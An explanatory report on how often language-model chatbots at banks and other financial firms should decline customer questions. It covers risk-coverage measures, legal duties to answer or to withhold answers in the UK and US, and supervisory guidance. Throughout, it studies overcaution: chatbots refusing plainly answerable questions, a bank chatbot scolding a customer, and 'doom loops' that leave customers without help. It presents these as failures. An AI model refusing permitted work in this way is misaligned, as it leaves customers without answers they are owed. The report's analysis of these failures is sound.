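# How often a language model should decline to answer in regulated financial work

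## What declining to answer means, and why finance makes it hard

Banks, brokers, insurers and financial advisers use language models to answer questions from customers and staff. The model can answer a question, decline it, or pass it to a person. Declining can protect the customer from a wrong answer and the firm from breaking the rules, but it also leaves someone without the information they wanted. Each firm therefore has to choose how often its model should decline, and defend that choice. No single rate suits all financial work, because the right rate depends on which questions the model receives, what the law requires for each, how well the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and what errors and referrals cost.

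A customer with a fixed-rate mortgage might ask a bank's chatbot what it would cost to pay off the loan in August. The lender may add an early repayment charge. *Early repayment charges*, a guide from the Financial Ombudsman Service, the UK body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms, describes this as a fee for reducing the loan early. The amount depends on the contract. Generation Home, a UK lender, charges 2% of the balance repaid in the first year of a two-year fixed rate and 5% in the first year of a five-year one. It lets borrowers repay 10% a year free, but calculates the 10% from the balance when the fixed rate began, while most lenders use the current balance. An answer that is correct for most mortgages can therefore be wrong for this customer's.

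Suppose the charge on this customer's loan is 3% until February and 2% for the year after that. A chatbot that quotes 3% for August answers correctly, and one that promises there will be no charge answers wrongly. Declining to give a figure is justified if the loan contract is missing from the files the chatbot can search. It is needless if the contract is there and the chatbot would have given the right figure.

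Banks can give customers wrong answers without using a language model. In July 2023 a couple with a buy-to-let mortgage asked their bank for the earliest date they could repay without a charge. The bank told them 1 February 2024, but the correct date was a year later. The bank blamed a typo. The couple gave their tenant notice and arranged a sale. In *DRN-5106745*, its 2024 decision on their complaint, the Financial Ombudsman Service let the charge stand and set compensation at £100, largely because the bank had given them correct information on several other occasions. A customer whose only source was a chatbot might have a stronger case.

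An older Virgin Money chatbot provides an example of a needless decline. Fortune (2025) reported that it scolded a customer for using the bank's own name. The bank replied that it had already scheduled improvements to that chatbot.

### Counting answers, declines and errors

Researchers use the word abstention for declining. The broadest map of the subject is a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), *Know Your Limits*, who define abstention simply as the refusal to answer a query. The basic measures need only a count. Say a chatbot receives 100 questions, answers 80 of them and gets 4 of those wrong. Its coverage, the share of all questions that it answers, is 80%. Its decline rate is the remaining 20%. Its selective error rate, the share of answered questions that it answers wrongly, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. With *C* for correct answers, *E* for wrong ones and *N* for all questions, the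 formulas in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) are:

coverage = (*C* + *E*) / *N*

selective error rate = *E* / (*C* + *E*)

Dividing the 4 errors by all 100 questions would give 4%, but this would count the declined questions as right answers. A chatbot that declines every question has a coverage of zero, and its selective error rate is undefined rather than 0%, because the formula would divide by zero.

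Neither number shows how many of the 20 declines were needless. To measure this, Wen and colleagues set out a table in which a person labels each question as one the system should answer or decline, then compares the label with what the system did. This catches refusals to answer plainly answerable questions. It is a little too coarse for the mortgage case, though, because this particular system might still have got a question wrong that was answerable in principle. To count needless declines strictly, a firm has to make the system draft an answer to each declined question, keep the draft from the customer, and grade it.

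### Moving the threshold

Most systems that decline because of uncertainty use a confidence signal and a threshold. The signal is a number meant to rise with the chance that an answer is right, and the system declines when the signal falls below the threshold. The study of such systems is called selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formal description, in which one function produces the answer, a second determines whether to release it, and a more selective system can reach a lower error rate by answering fewer questions.

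Plotting the selective error rate against coverage, for every possible threshold, gives the risk-coverage curve. Three points on an invented curve show its usual shape:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Selective error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12 | 12% | 0 |
| Moderate | 80 | 4 | 5% | 12 |
| High | 50 | 1 | 2% | 39 |

Going from no threshold to a moderate one removes 8 errors and withholds 12 right answers, or 1.5 for each error avoided. Going from moderate to high removes only 3 more errors and withholds 27 more right answers, or 9 for each error. Avoiding each further error thus means withholding more right answers as the threshold rises, at least when the signal ranks most of the errors near the bottom. How high to set the threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with a decline, a problem Chow treated in general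 form in 1970.

All of this assumes that the signal helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it were random, declining 20 questions would remove right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so about 10 of the remaining 80 answers would be wrong and the error rate would stay at 12%. A signal is calibrated if answers with a stated 90% chance of being right are right 90% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a short proof that raising the threshold on a calibrated signal cannot increase the average error among the remaining answers, because it drops the answers most likely to be wrong. The same argument works whenever a higher score always goes with a lower chance of error. Real signals often fall short, however. Wen and colleagues report that neither a language model's internal probabilities nor the confidence it states in words is reliably well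 calibrated.

The curve also shows why a selective error rate means little by itself. A chatbot with a 3% error rate at 40% coverage may be better or worse than one with a 5% error rate at 80% coverage, and the only way to tell is to measure both at the same coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore makes its comparisons at matched coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports error rates at 80% and 90% coverage, along with the area under the whole curve, where lower is better.

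A decline rate means even less by itself, because a firm can hit its target rate exactly and still decline the wrong questions. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small models to choose, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One model, trained on explanations written by a larger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and was able to solve 81.8%, so its overall rate was almost perfect. Yet only 79.0% of its individual choices were right, fewer than the 81.8% it would have got right by attempting everything. The same starting model, trained with reinforcement learning instead, chose correctly 87.8% of the time. These were mathematics problems, not bank enquiries, but the same arithmetic applies to a firm's decline rate.

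### Uncertainty, law and scope

The declines discussed so far all come from doubt about the answer. Wen and colleagues use a broader scheme, in which a system considers whether the question has an answer, whether the model is confident in its reply, and whether the question and reply are compatible with human values such as safety and privacy. Each test produces a value between 0 and 1. A zero on any test means a full refusal, and the designer decides how to combine intermediate values. The scheme suits a general-purpose assistant, but it has no separate test for financial rules or for the limits a firm puts on its own software, both of which also lead to declines in regulated work.

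An uncertainty decline happens because the answer is likely to be wrong or the evidence for it is missing. Missing evidence is a particular hazard in retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in which the system fetches documents and then answers from them. If it fetches the general price list instead of the customer's contract, the model can summarise the list accurately and still misstate the charge. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman (2025) describes a mortgage adviser who made the same mistake, quoting a couple an early repayment charge from publicly available information. Three days before completion, their lender told them the real charge was considerably higher.

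A legal decline happens because answering would break a rule, however confident the model is. For example, a customer might ask a firm that offers information but not regulated advice whether to sell a particular fund. The model should decline even if it has an excellent answer, so raising or lowering the confidence threshold is the wrong way to control these declines.

In a scope decline, the system declines because the firm has not approved it for that kind of question. Approval is part of model risk management, the process by which a financial firm tests, approves, monitors and challenges the models it relies on. For example, a bank might approve a chatbot for questions about cards and opening hours but exclude mortgage questions until someone has tested its answers to them, even though those answers might well be right.

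A single combined decline rate doesn't distinguish these kinds of decline. Imagine two banks whose chatbots each decline 20 questions in 100. At the first, all 20 are uncertainty declines on ordinary account questions, and a better document search might halve them. At the second, 15 are requests for advice that the firm may not give, 3 fall outside the approved scope and 2 are uncertain. Nothing at the second bank needs fixing, and a manager who told it to cut its rate to 10% would be telling it to break the law. The combined rate can also stay at 20% while two faults develop, if legal declines fall by 5 because a rule filter has stopped working and uncertainty declines rise by 5 because a document index is out of date.

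### Ways of not quite answering

A system has more options than a full answer and "I can't help with that". Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a spectrum that includes hedged replies and replies that lay out several views without choosing one. In a partial answer, the mortgage chatbot might explain how early repayment charges work and mention the yearly allowance, but leave out the figure for this loan. That is often useful, but it is risky if the customer cannot tell that something is missing. In a case published by the Financial Ombudsman Service, a lender's statement of the sum needed to clear a mortgage left out a £1,500 early repayment charge, though each figure it did include may have been correct. The borrower planned a house purchase around the statement, and the ombudsman told the lender to pay compensation for the upset.

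A clarifying question ("Which of your two mortgages do you mean?") postpones the decision to answer or decline. Wen and colleagues argue that abstention should often lead to this kind of follow-up instead of ending the conversation. A firm that logs every clarifying question as a decline will report a higher decline rate than one that waits until the conversation ends to count. Waiting is better, because customers care whether they eventually get an answer.

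Referral means passing a declined question to a person. Virgin Money's newer chatbot, Redi, can hand over to a human agent when it cannot answer an initial query, according to Fortune. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes "doom loops" in which customers whose problem the chatbot cannot handle keep getting the same unhelpful replies, with no way to reach a person. One complainant was trying to pay a credit card bill on its due date and expected a late fee as a result.

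### Two ways to breach a duty

In many settings a designer can treat refusal as the safe default, but not in finance, because a firm can have a duty to answer its customer as well as to be accurate.

The UK rules include both obligations. Under the Consumer Duty, the FCA, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, requires communications with retail customers to be "clear, fair and not misleading". A chatbot that misstates a repayment charge could breach this requirement. The Duty also requires firms to ensure that customers face no unreasonable barriers when they make general enquiries, and the FCA's guidance counts unreasonably onerous or time-consuming steps as barriers. Refusing simple questions and offering no way forward could therefore be a breach too. Firms can't solve this by adding warnings to every reply, because the guidance also tells them to avoid unnecessary disclaimers.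 However, firms must build in "appropriate friction" where it reduces the risk of harm, so a decline is not a barrier merely because it slows the customer down.

The CFPB warned in its 2023 report that a wrong answer may break the law where the law requires accurate information, and that chatbots that block access to human support can also lead to violations. The bureau said the report was not a legal interpretation, so it is better read as a warning than as a rule.

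Customers complain both when a chatbot gives a wrong answer and when it fails to help. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press article, describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for invented chatbot answers that sound like company policy. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5841033*, a Santander customer who needed his full credit card number got no help from the chatbot, then spent about three and a half minutes in the automated phone system without reaching anyone. The Lending Standards Board's *Customer Outcomes in Digital Communication Journeys* (2025) covered 190 mystery-shopping journeys through the webchat services of ten UK banks and lenders. Only 41% of the shoppers who dealt with a chatbot found it helpful, according to Financial Reporter's *Chatbot services failing to pick up on signs of financial distress*. An unhelpful reply is not always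 a decline, so that figure doesn't measure decline rates, but it does suggest that many customers leave without what they wanted.

American mortgage law puts the duty to answer and the duty to be accurate in a single sentence. Under the U.S. Code's *Requests for payoff amounts of home loan*, a lender or loan servicer that receives a written request for the payoff balance, the sum that would clear the loan, must send an accurate figure within a reasonable time and no later than seven business days. Sending a wrong figure or none at all breaches the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) accordingly lists failure to provide an accurate payoff balance as a servicing error.

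But that duty falls on the lender or servicer, not its chatbot. If the chatbot declines to quote a balance and passes the written request to staff who send the right figure two days later, the firm has most likely complied. If nobody picks up the request, the firm is in breach after the seventh business day, even though the chatbot gave no wrong answer.

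## Sorting questions: answers that are owed, allowed or forbidden

Declining a question can itself put a firm in breach, so the firm has to know its legal duties before it sets any confidence threshold. It can start by listing the questions it expects and sorting them into three groups. The firm owes the customer an answer to some questions, so the system may hand these to a person but may not refuse them outright. The firm must not answer others, however confident the system is. It is allowed to answer the rest, and these are the only questions for which the confidence threshold alone decides whether the customer gets an answer.

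Questions have to be sorted country by country, and often firm by firm, because a company needs the right permission to answer some of them.

### Answers the firm owes

People who are refused a credit card often ask why, and in the United States, Regulation B requires the lender to tell them. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the CFPB's text of the rule with official comments, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses a consumer, the written notice must either give specific reasons or explain the right to request them. An applicant who gets only the explanation has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to reply. Looser rules cover business applicants with revenue above $1 million.

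The lender must name the main factors it actually used, even one as odd as the age of the applicant's car. Citing its internal standards or a failed credit score doesn't meet this duty. The system should fetch the reasons the lender recorded with the decision rather than compose its own, because a language model could write a sensible paragraph about debt and income that has nothing to do with why this applicant was refused. If the system can't find the recorded reasons, it should pass the question on. The list will usually be short, since the comments advise that more than four reasons are unlikely to help and don't require the lender to explain how each factor counted against the applicant.

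A chatbot that answers too freely can also trigger a notice requirement under Regulation B. Suppose someone who has not yet applied asks whether the bank would give them a mortgage despite a past bankruptcy. If the bank evaluates their information and replies that it would not approve them because of the bankruptcy, the CFPB's comments treat that reply as a denial of credit, and the bank must give notice. A chatbot could therefore turn down a mortgage applicant without anyone at the bank knowing there had been an application. Explaining the lending criteria and how to apply is safer.

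These duties remain in force after two recent rounds of deregulation. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists the changes that took effect on 21 July 2026: the end of the "effects test" for discrimination, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on special-purpose credit programmes. None of them concerns the notice of refusal. In 2025 the CFPB had withdrawn two circulars about these notices, including one on credit decisions made by complex algorithms. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation, so a lender that stopped giving them because of the withdrawal would still be in breach.

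Payment errors are harder to sort because customers describe them in so many ways. Regulation E covers electronic transfers to and from consumer accounts in the United States, and the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* defines "error" more widely than most people would. The definition includes unauthorised payments and requests for more information about a transfer, even when the customer is only trying to find out whether something is wrong. "What is this $54 debit?" can therefore trigger the procedure, but a routine question about a balance does not, nor does "Did my rent go out on Friday?" if the customer is only checking.

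Once a customer gives notice of an error, the bank has 10 business days to determine whether one occurred. It can usually take up to 45 days if it credits the disputed amount to the account in the meantime. It must report the result within three business days of finishing its investigation and correct any error within one business day of finding it. The notice may be oral and need not include an account number, as long as the bank can identify the account. The bank may ask for written confirmation, but it can't wait for this before investigating.

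A bank may require customers to report errors at one phone number or address, but it must then have reasonable procedures for referring people who try another way. A chatbot that gives the number or connects the call probably meets that condition, while one that only replies "I can't help with disputes" probably doesn't. If the bank has no such restriction, a message typed to the chatbot may well count as notice. In that case, a customer who spent a week messaging the chatbot without getting anywhere would have used up half of the bank's 10 business days.

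Complaints raise the same difficulty in the UK. Under the FCA's complaint-handling rules, a complaint is any expression of dissatisfaction, spoken or written and justified or not, that alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience, even if the customer never uses the word "complaint". The firm must acknowledge it promptly and usually has eight weeks to send a final response, with a shorter limit for many payment complaints. A chatbot may classify "I missed my payment because nobody picked up the phone" as a question about missed payments, and if it only gives a correct answer about late fees, the complaint goes unrecorded. The United States has no single equivalent covering every financial firm. Its duties apply to particular products, as with Regulation E.

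For all these questions, a firm can still use a confidence threshold to decide whether the system's draft goes to the customer. But when confidence falls below it, the system has to hand over the question with a record of when the question arrived.

### The CFPB's chatbot paper, and whether it still stands

The CFPB's 2023 paper on chatbots, the source of the "doom loops" described earlier, shows how customers can fail to get answers they are owed. The CFPB warned that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only when the customer uses particular words, and may repeat the information the customer is disputing. In one complaint, a chat service promised to open a dispute and credit the customer's account within 48 hours, but did neither. A second chat agent admitted this and made the same promise, and the customer was talking to a third when they wrote to the bureau. Another person had received a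 debt collection notice for money they said they did not owe. The collector's online chat kept telling them to log in, but they had no account.

Nobody openly refused to help in either case. A firm that counted only messages such as "I can't answer that" would have recorded no declines, though neither customer got the answer they wanted. These are individual complaints chosen to illustrate a problem, so they can't show how common it is. The CFPB also cited a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed to reach a human afterwards, but that survey covered customer service generally.

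The bureau has pulled back a long way since 2023, but it has not withdrawn the paper. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) cancelled 67 guidance documents. The chatbot paper was not among them, but a 2022 circular it relied on, about protecting customers' data, was. The bureau has since labelled the paper's press release and a companion blog post as archived and possibly outdated, but the web version of the paper had no such label in July 2026. Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, reports that the bureau plans to stop publishing customers' own accounts because it considers them one-sided. This may make the next paper of this kind harder to write or to check.

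None of this changes what banks must do, because the paper never had legal force and banks' obligations come from statutes and regulations that remain in place. The bureau announced in the 2025 notice that it would cut its enforcement back to what the law requires of it, but state attorneys general and other federal regulators can still act. The paper is still useful as a list of ways a chatbot can fail a customer.

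States and cities have begun to treat access to a person as something companies owe their customers, so a request to speak to someone may soon belong among the owed questions for many American firms. From 1 January 2027, a California law, AB 1609, will give companies with revenue above $500 million 15 minutes to connect a customer who asks for a person, or to arrange a call back, and each breach can bring a fine of up to $5,000, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The California Assembly's *AB 1609* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in April, mentions an exemption for certain utilities but none for banks, so lawyers would need to check the final text. New York City has proposed a rule that would also bar companies from repeatedly sending customers to menus that don't answer their questions, as Sundaram (2026) reports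 in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. In Colorado, new rules on automated decisions cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may refuse a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

### Where information ends and advice begins

Most of the forbidden answers that customers want are investment advice. A firm may generally explain what a fund invests in and what it charges, but it may tell a customer to sell the fund only if its permissions allow it.

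In the UK, an authorised firm generally gives regulated investment advice when it makes a personal recommendation. This is a recommendation to buy, sell or hold a particular investment that the firm either presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. A firm that says "Shares have usually beaten cash over long periods" isn't recommending a particular investment, but one that says "With two years to retirement, you should move out of your technology fund" is plainly making a personal recommendation. The test is wider for companies without authorisation, whose comments on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment can be regulated advice even if they aren't personal.

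American law draws the line differently. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people in the business of advising others, for pay, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court held that publishers of impersonal newsletters fell outside the Act, so tailoring matters here too. Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a security or an investment strategy. The Securities and Exchange Commission chose not to define "recommendation" precisely. It asks whether a message could reasonably be seen as a call to action, and the more closely a message is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. An American broker may therefore be free to recommend a fund, but it still has to decide whether its chatbot can meet the best-interest standard.

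Both countries' tests are a problem for language models, because a model adapts its answer to what the customer has told it. Suppose a customer says she is 58, plans to retire at 60 and has most of her savings in one technology fund, then asks about the risks of concentrated funds. The question only calls for general information, but a reply that connects those risks to her age and her fund, and suggests spreading the money, could be a personal recommendation. Adding "this is not financial advice" would probably not change that, because the classification depends on the substance of the reply. A firm that sorts only the incoming questions would miss this, so it also has to check the drafted answers.

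Since 2026 the UK has had a middle category called "targeted support", which the law firm Freshfields places between generic guidance and individual advice. The FCA published near-final rules for it in *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025), and its Board confirmed them on 26 February 2026 with only minor changes. A firm with the new permission can make suggestions designed for groups of customers who share certain characteristics. It doesn't have to assess whether a suggestion suits each individual (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support For Pensions*), but the Consumer Duty and product design rules still apply. KPMG (2025) expected the regime to begin on 6 April 2026.

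This changes which category some questions fall into. A customer might have £30,000 in a current account and ask what people in that position usually do with it. Before the new rules, a firm without permission to advise would have given only general information about saving and investing. With permission for targeted support, it can define a group in advance, such as customers with large cash balances and no expensive debts, and prepare a suggestion for that group. The chatbot can then check whether the customer belongs to the group and deliver the suggestion, but it should not tailor the suggestion further. A model that rewrites it to account for the customer's divorce and planned house move is moving towards individual advice, which needs a different permission.

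### Other people's data, and refusals that give something away

A bank must also keep one customer's information from another. In the UK this duty comes from data protection law, and in the United States mainly from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Banks usually protect this information by giving the chatbot access only to the logged-in customer's records, since a model can't reveal a balance it never receives. The refusal still needs careful wording. If a customer asks for her husband's balance, replying "I can't discuss his account" confirms that he has one. The chatbot can avoid this by saying "I can only discuss accounts that you hold or are authorised to use."

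A bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities when it suspects money laundering or another crime. Under US rules, the report and any information that would reveal its existence are confidential. In the UK, staff who tip off a customer about a report commit a crime under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. So a bank that has filed a report can't say yes when the customer asks, "Have you reported me?"

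It can't safely say no to the others, either. Suppose 1,000 customers ask this question and the bank has filed reports on 20 of them. If the chatbot truthfully tells the other 980 that no report exists and declines to answer the 20, every customer who gets a refusal can tell that they are the subject of a report. Mixing in a few refusals for ordinary uncertainty doesn't help much. If the chatbot also declines to answer 10 of the 980 at random, a customer who gets a refusal still has a 20 in 30 chance, or 67%, of being the subject of a report. Customers learn nothing from a refusal only if the chatbot gives all 1,000 the same reply, because each customer's chance then stays at 2%.

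The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network reasoned the same way in its 2010 rule on the confidentiality of these reports. It advised banks to protect statements that they had *not* filed a report, since otherwise declining to answer in the remaining cases would reveal that they had. The chatbot should not give a false "no" either, because that would mislead the customer. The best reply is a fixed sentence explaining that the bank never tells any customer whether it has made such a report. The chatbot should have no access to the reports, so that they cannot influence its wording. The bank must also handle all these questions the same way after the refusal. If it sends one customer's question to a queue called "financial crime" and everyone else's to general enquiries, that customer could infer that a report may exist.

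"Why is my payment late?" is more difficult, because the bank can't give everyone the same refusal. Most late payments have an ordinary cause, such as a wrong account number, and customers need to know it. The bank could use one approved phrase, such as "we are completing checks on this payment", for several kinds of delay, including routine identity and fraud checks. Suppose 100 customers ask, 85 receive a specific explanation and 15 receive the phrase, and the bank has filed reports on 3 of those 15. A customer who receives the phrase then has a 20% chance of being the subject of a report, compared with 3% for all customers who ask. The phrase therefore leaks significant information, though it falls well short of confirming a report. The bank's anti-money-laundering specialists should decide whether that is acceptable, rather than leaving a language model to decide in each conversation.

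### Ten questions sorted

The questions below assume that the customer has logged in, except where the table indicates otherwise.

| Question | Duty | Proper behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did you refuse my card application?" (US) | Owed under Regulation B | Give the recorded reasons or refer; never compose new ones |
| "What is this $54 debit? I don't recognise it." (US) | Owed under Regulation E | Log the time, start the error procedure or connect the customer to the right channel |
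| "Did my rent go out on Friday?" (US) | Not an error notice, but a large bank must still answer in a timely manner | Answer from the account record; refer if the record is unavailable |
| "I missed my payment because nobody picked up the phone." (UK) | Probably a complaint, so handling is owed | Record it as a complaint, acknowledge it and refer |
| "Would you give me a mortgage after my bankruptcy?" (US, not yet an applicant) | General information is allowed; a personal "no" may be a denial of credit | Explain the criteria and how to apply |
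| "Should I sell my technology fund?" (UK, firm without permission to advise) | A recommendation is forbidden | Decline to recommend; offer facts about the fund and say where to get advice |
| "I have £30,000 in cash. What do people like me do with it?" (UK, firm with targeted support permission) | Allowed within that permission | Check whether the customer fits a defined group; give the prepared suggestion or general information |
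| "What is my husband's balance?" (UK or US) | Forbidden unless the customer has authority over the account | Use a refusal that doesn't confirm whether he has an account |
| "Have you reported me for suspicious activity?" (UK or US) | Forbidden | Give every customer the same fixed reply |
| "How does a variable rate differ from a fixed one?" (UK or US) | Allowed | Answer if the confidence signal is above the threshold |

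The rent question shows that a question's group can depend on the bank. It falls outside Regulation E's error procedure, but a federal statute quoted in the CFPB's 2025 notice requires large banks and credit unions to comply with a customer's request for information "in a timely manner". A small bank might treat an answer as allowed but not owed.

A single message can also belong to more than one group. A customer might write, "You've frozen my account, I can't pay my rent, and I want to know if you've reported me." In the UK, the bank owes this customer complaint handling. It must not reveal whether a report exists, but it may explain which bills the customer can pay by other means. A system that applies one label to the whole message will get part of it wrong. If it labels the message forbidden and stops, nobody handles the complaint. The system needs to split the message, refuse one part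 in the fixed wording and refer the rest.

Firms often use a language model to sort the questions, which introduces errors of its own. Suppose 200 messages in 10,000 report a payment error and the sorter catches 95% of them. Legal deadlines then start running for ten customers without anyone at the bank noticing. Lowering the sorter's threshold so that it catches 198 might also send several hundred ordinary questions to staff. When an answer is owed, that is often worthwhile, because a needless referral takes some staff time while a missed dispute can cost the customer money and put the bank in breach. Such broad filtering suits advice less well, because a filter that catches every mention of a fund would also block customers who only want to know what it charges.

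The allowed group includes much of what people ask a bank each day, such as how to replace a card or what a term in a contract means. The firm may still put some of these questions outside the system's approved scope. The law on what may be said doesn't require the system to refuse the others, but the firm remains responsible for the accuracy of the answers. Whether the system should reply then depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

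## What supervisors ask for

Once a firm has sorted its questions, it still has to choose how confident the system must be before it answers the permitted ones. No supervisor appears to have published a number for this. The main supervisory texts on models and AI in finance set no maximum decline rate or error rate and give no formula for choosing one. Supervisors mostly ask firms to state what the system is for, set their own limits, test and monitor the system against them, and let someone independent question the results.

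These texts differ in legal force. A statute or regulation binds the firm, and a regulator can punish a breach. Guidance describes what a supervisor considers good practice. A bank that ignores it may face awkward questions from examiners, the officials who inspect banks, but ignoring it doesn't in itself break the law. Some recent American documents have even less force, because the agencies that issued them say they don't expect banks to follow them.

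### American model guidance before and after April 2026

For fifteen years the main US guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Under SR 11-7, validating a model meant checking that its design was sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its output with actual results, which is called outcomes analysis. The guidance also called for "effective challenge," meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find a model's faults and the independence and influence to get them corrected.

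Outcomes analysis suits credit models. If a model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, the bank can wait and count the defaults. No later event shows whether a chatbot described an overdraft fee correctly, so someone has to compare its answers with the price list or the contract. To check whether the chatbot was right to decline, someone also has to grade the drafts that the bank withheld.

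On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps validation, outcomes analysis and effective challenge. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC sent it to national banks with a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on the subject.

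The new guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with little human direction. The agencies say they left them out because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A language model that answers customers is generative AI, so the main American guidance on testing models doesn't cover it.

SR 26-2 sets no error limit, even for the models it covers. It advises banks to consider adjusting or rebuilding a model when errors persist outside "the banking organization's established performance thresholds", and leaves each bank to set those thresholds.

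The agencies also state that they won't criticise a bank for failing to comply with SR 26-2. This follows their general policy on guidance and isn't specific to AI. A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. For example, an examiner can act if a bank's credit model misprices thousands of loans because nobody was checking it.

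In another footnote, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover, so banks are still expected to govern their chatbots despite the exclusion.

The exclusion may not cover every part of a chatbot. Suppose a language model drafts each reply, a small statistical model estimates the probability that the draft is right, and a fixed rule blocks any reply that recommends a fund. The guidance excludes the language model because it is generative and the fixed rule because it is simple rule-based software. But the statistical model turns data into a quantitative estimate and generates no text, so it fits the guidance's definition of a model. Its estimate also determines which questions the chatbot declines. A bank that asked the language model to rate its own confidence would have no such component. SR 26-2 doesn't discuss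 systems that mix covered and excluded parts, so a large bank would be wise to validate the statistical model as it would any other.

The agencies promised a request for information (a public call for comment) covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In April the OCC expected it "in the near future", but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

### The OCC's questions for examiners

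The OCC has since issued its own document, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November 2026 that introduced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The term "super intelligence" follows an executive order. The OCC defines it as the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities, so it includes ordinary customer-service chatbots.

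Several of the framework's sixteen components bear directly on declining. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the first as permitted use. Before deployment, a bank may document what a system should and should not do, which data it can access, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. For a chatbot, much of that document would list when to decline and when to refer.

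The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" approves an output before anyone uses it, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and can intervene. If a chatbot sends a doubtful draft to an employee who corrects it before the customer sees it, the employee is in the loop. A manager who watches a live display of the chatbot's replies and can switch it off is on the loop. The manager might prevent further wrong answers but can't take back those already sent. The framework links the choice between the two to the possible consequences, how easily the bank could reverse them and how many cases the system handles.

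Those consequences also determine how strict the other controls should be. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. By the same reasoning, a bank should want more certainty before its chatbot reschedules a mortgage payment than before it gives a branch's opening hours, even if the same language model does both.

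The framework covers monitoring of both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An average can hide those events. Suppose a chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month and gets 500 wrong, a selective error rate of 1%. Of the 50,000 questions, 400 concern early repayment charges, and the chatbot gets 40 of them wrong, or 10%. If a faulty document index doubles those errors to 80, the overall rate rises only to 1.08%. A manager watching the average would probably take this for ordinary variation, even though a fifth of the customers asking about these charges got a wrong answer.

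Morrison Foerster report that the right amount, rigour and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. The framework's summary of these points contains no pass mark, and its wording is permissive throughout: a bank "may" document, "may" assess, and "could" strengthen its controls.

The OCC's framework for bank examiners sets no expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't even expect banks to use it to assess their own AI. So a bank doesn't breach the framework by having no written list of permitted uses for its chatbot.

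The guidance may matter more in practice than its nonbinding status suggests. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. Federal examiners were already asking about AI during routine examinations in June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). A bank that knows which questions its examiner has been given will usually prepare answers.

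Banks set a "risk appetite", a statement of how much risk the board will accept, and a limit on chatbot errors would fit naturally into it. The OCC doesn't require a separate risk appetite for AI, an omission that is especially relevant to decline rates. It does want banks to measure and control whatever AI adds to their existing risks, so a bank could put its chatbot error limit under compliance or operational risk. The OCC's approach doesn't indicate whether that limit should be 1% or 5%.

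### Brokers, state banks and bought-in systems

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, includes a section on generative AI in its 2026 oversight report. FINRA says its existing rules apply whatever technology a broker uses, and the report creates no new duties. FINRA suggests testing a system for accuracy and reliability, keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of the model was in use, and having people check outputs for errors. Recording the version matters for declines because an updated model can decline more or fewer questions at the same threshold. If a broker's decline rate rose from 12% to 19%, the broker might not be able to tell without that record whether the model or the customers' questions had changed.

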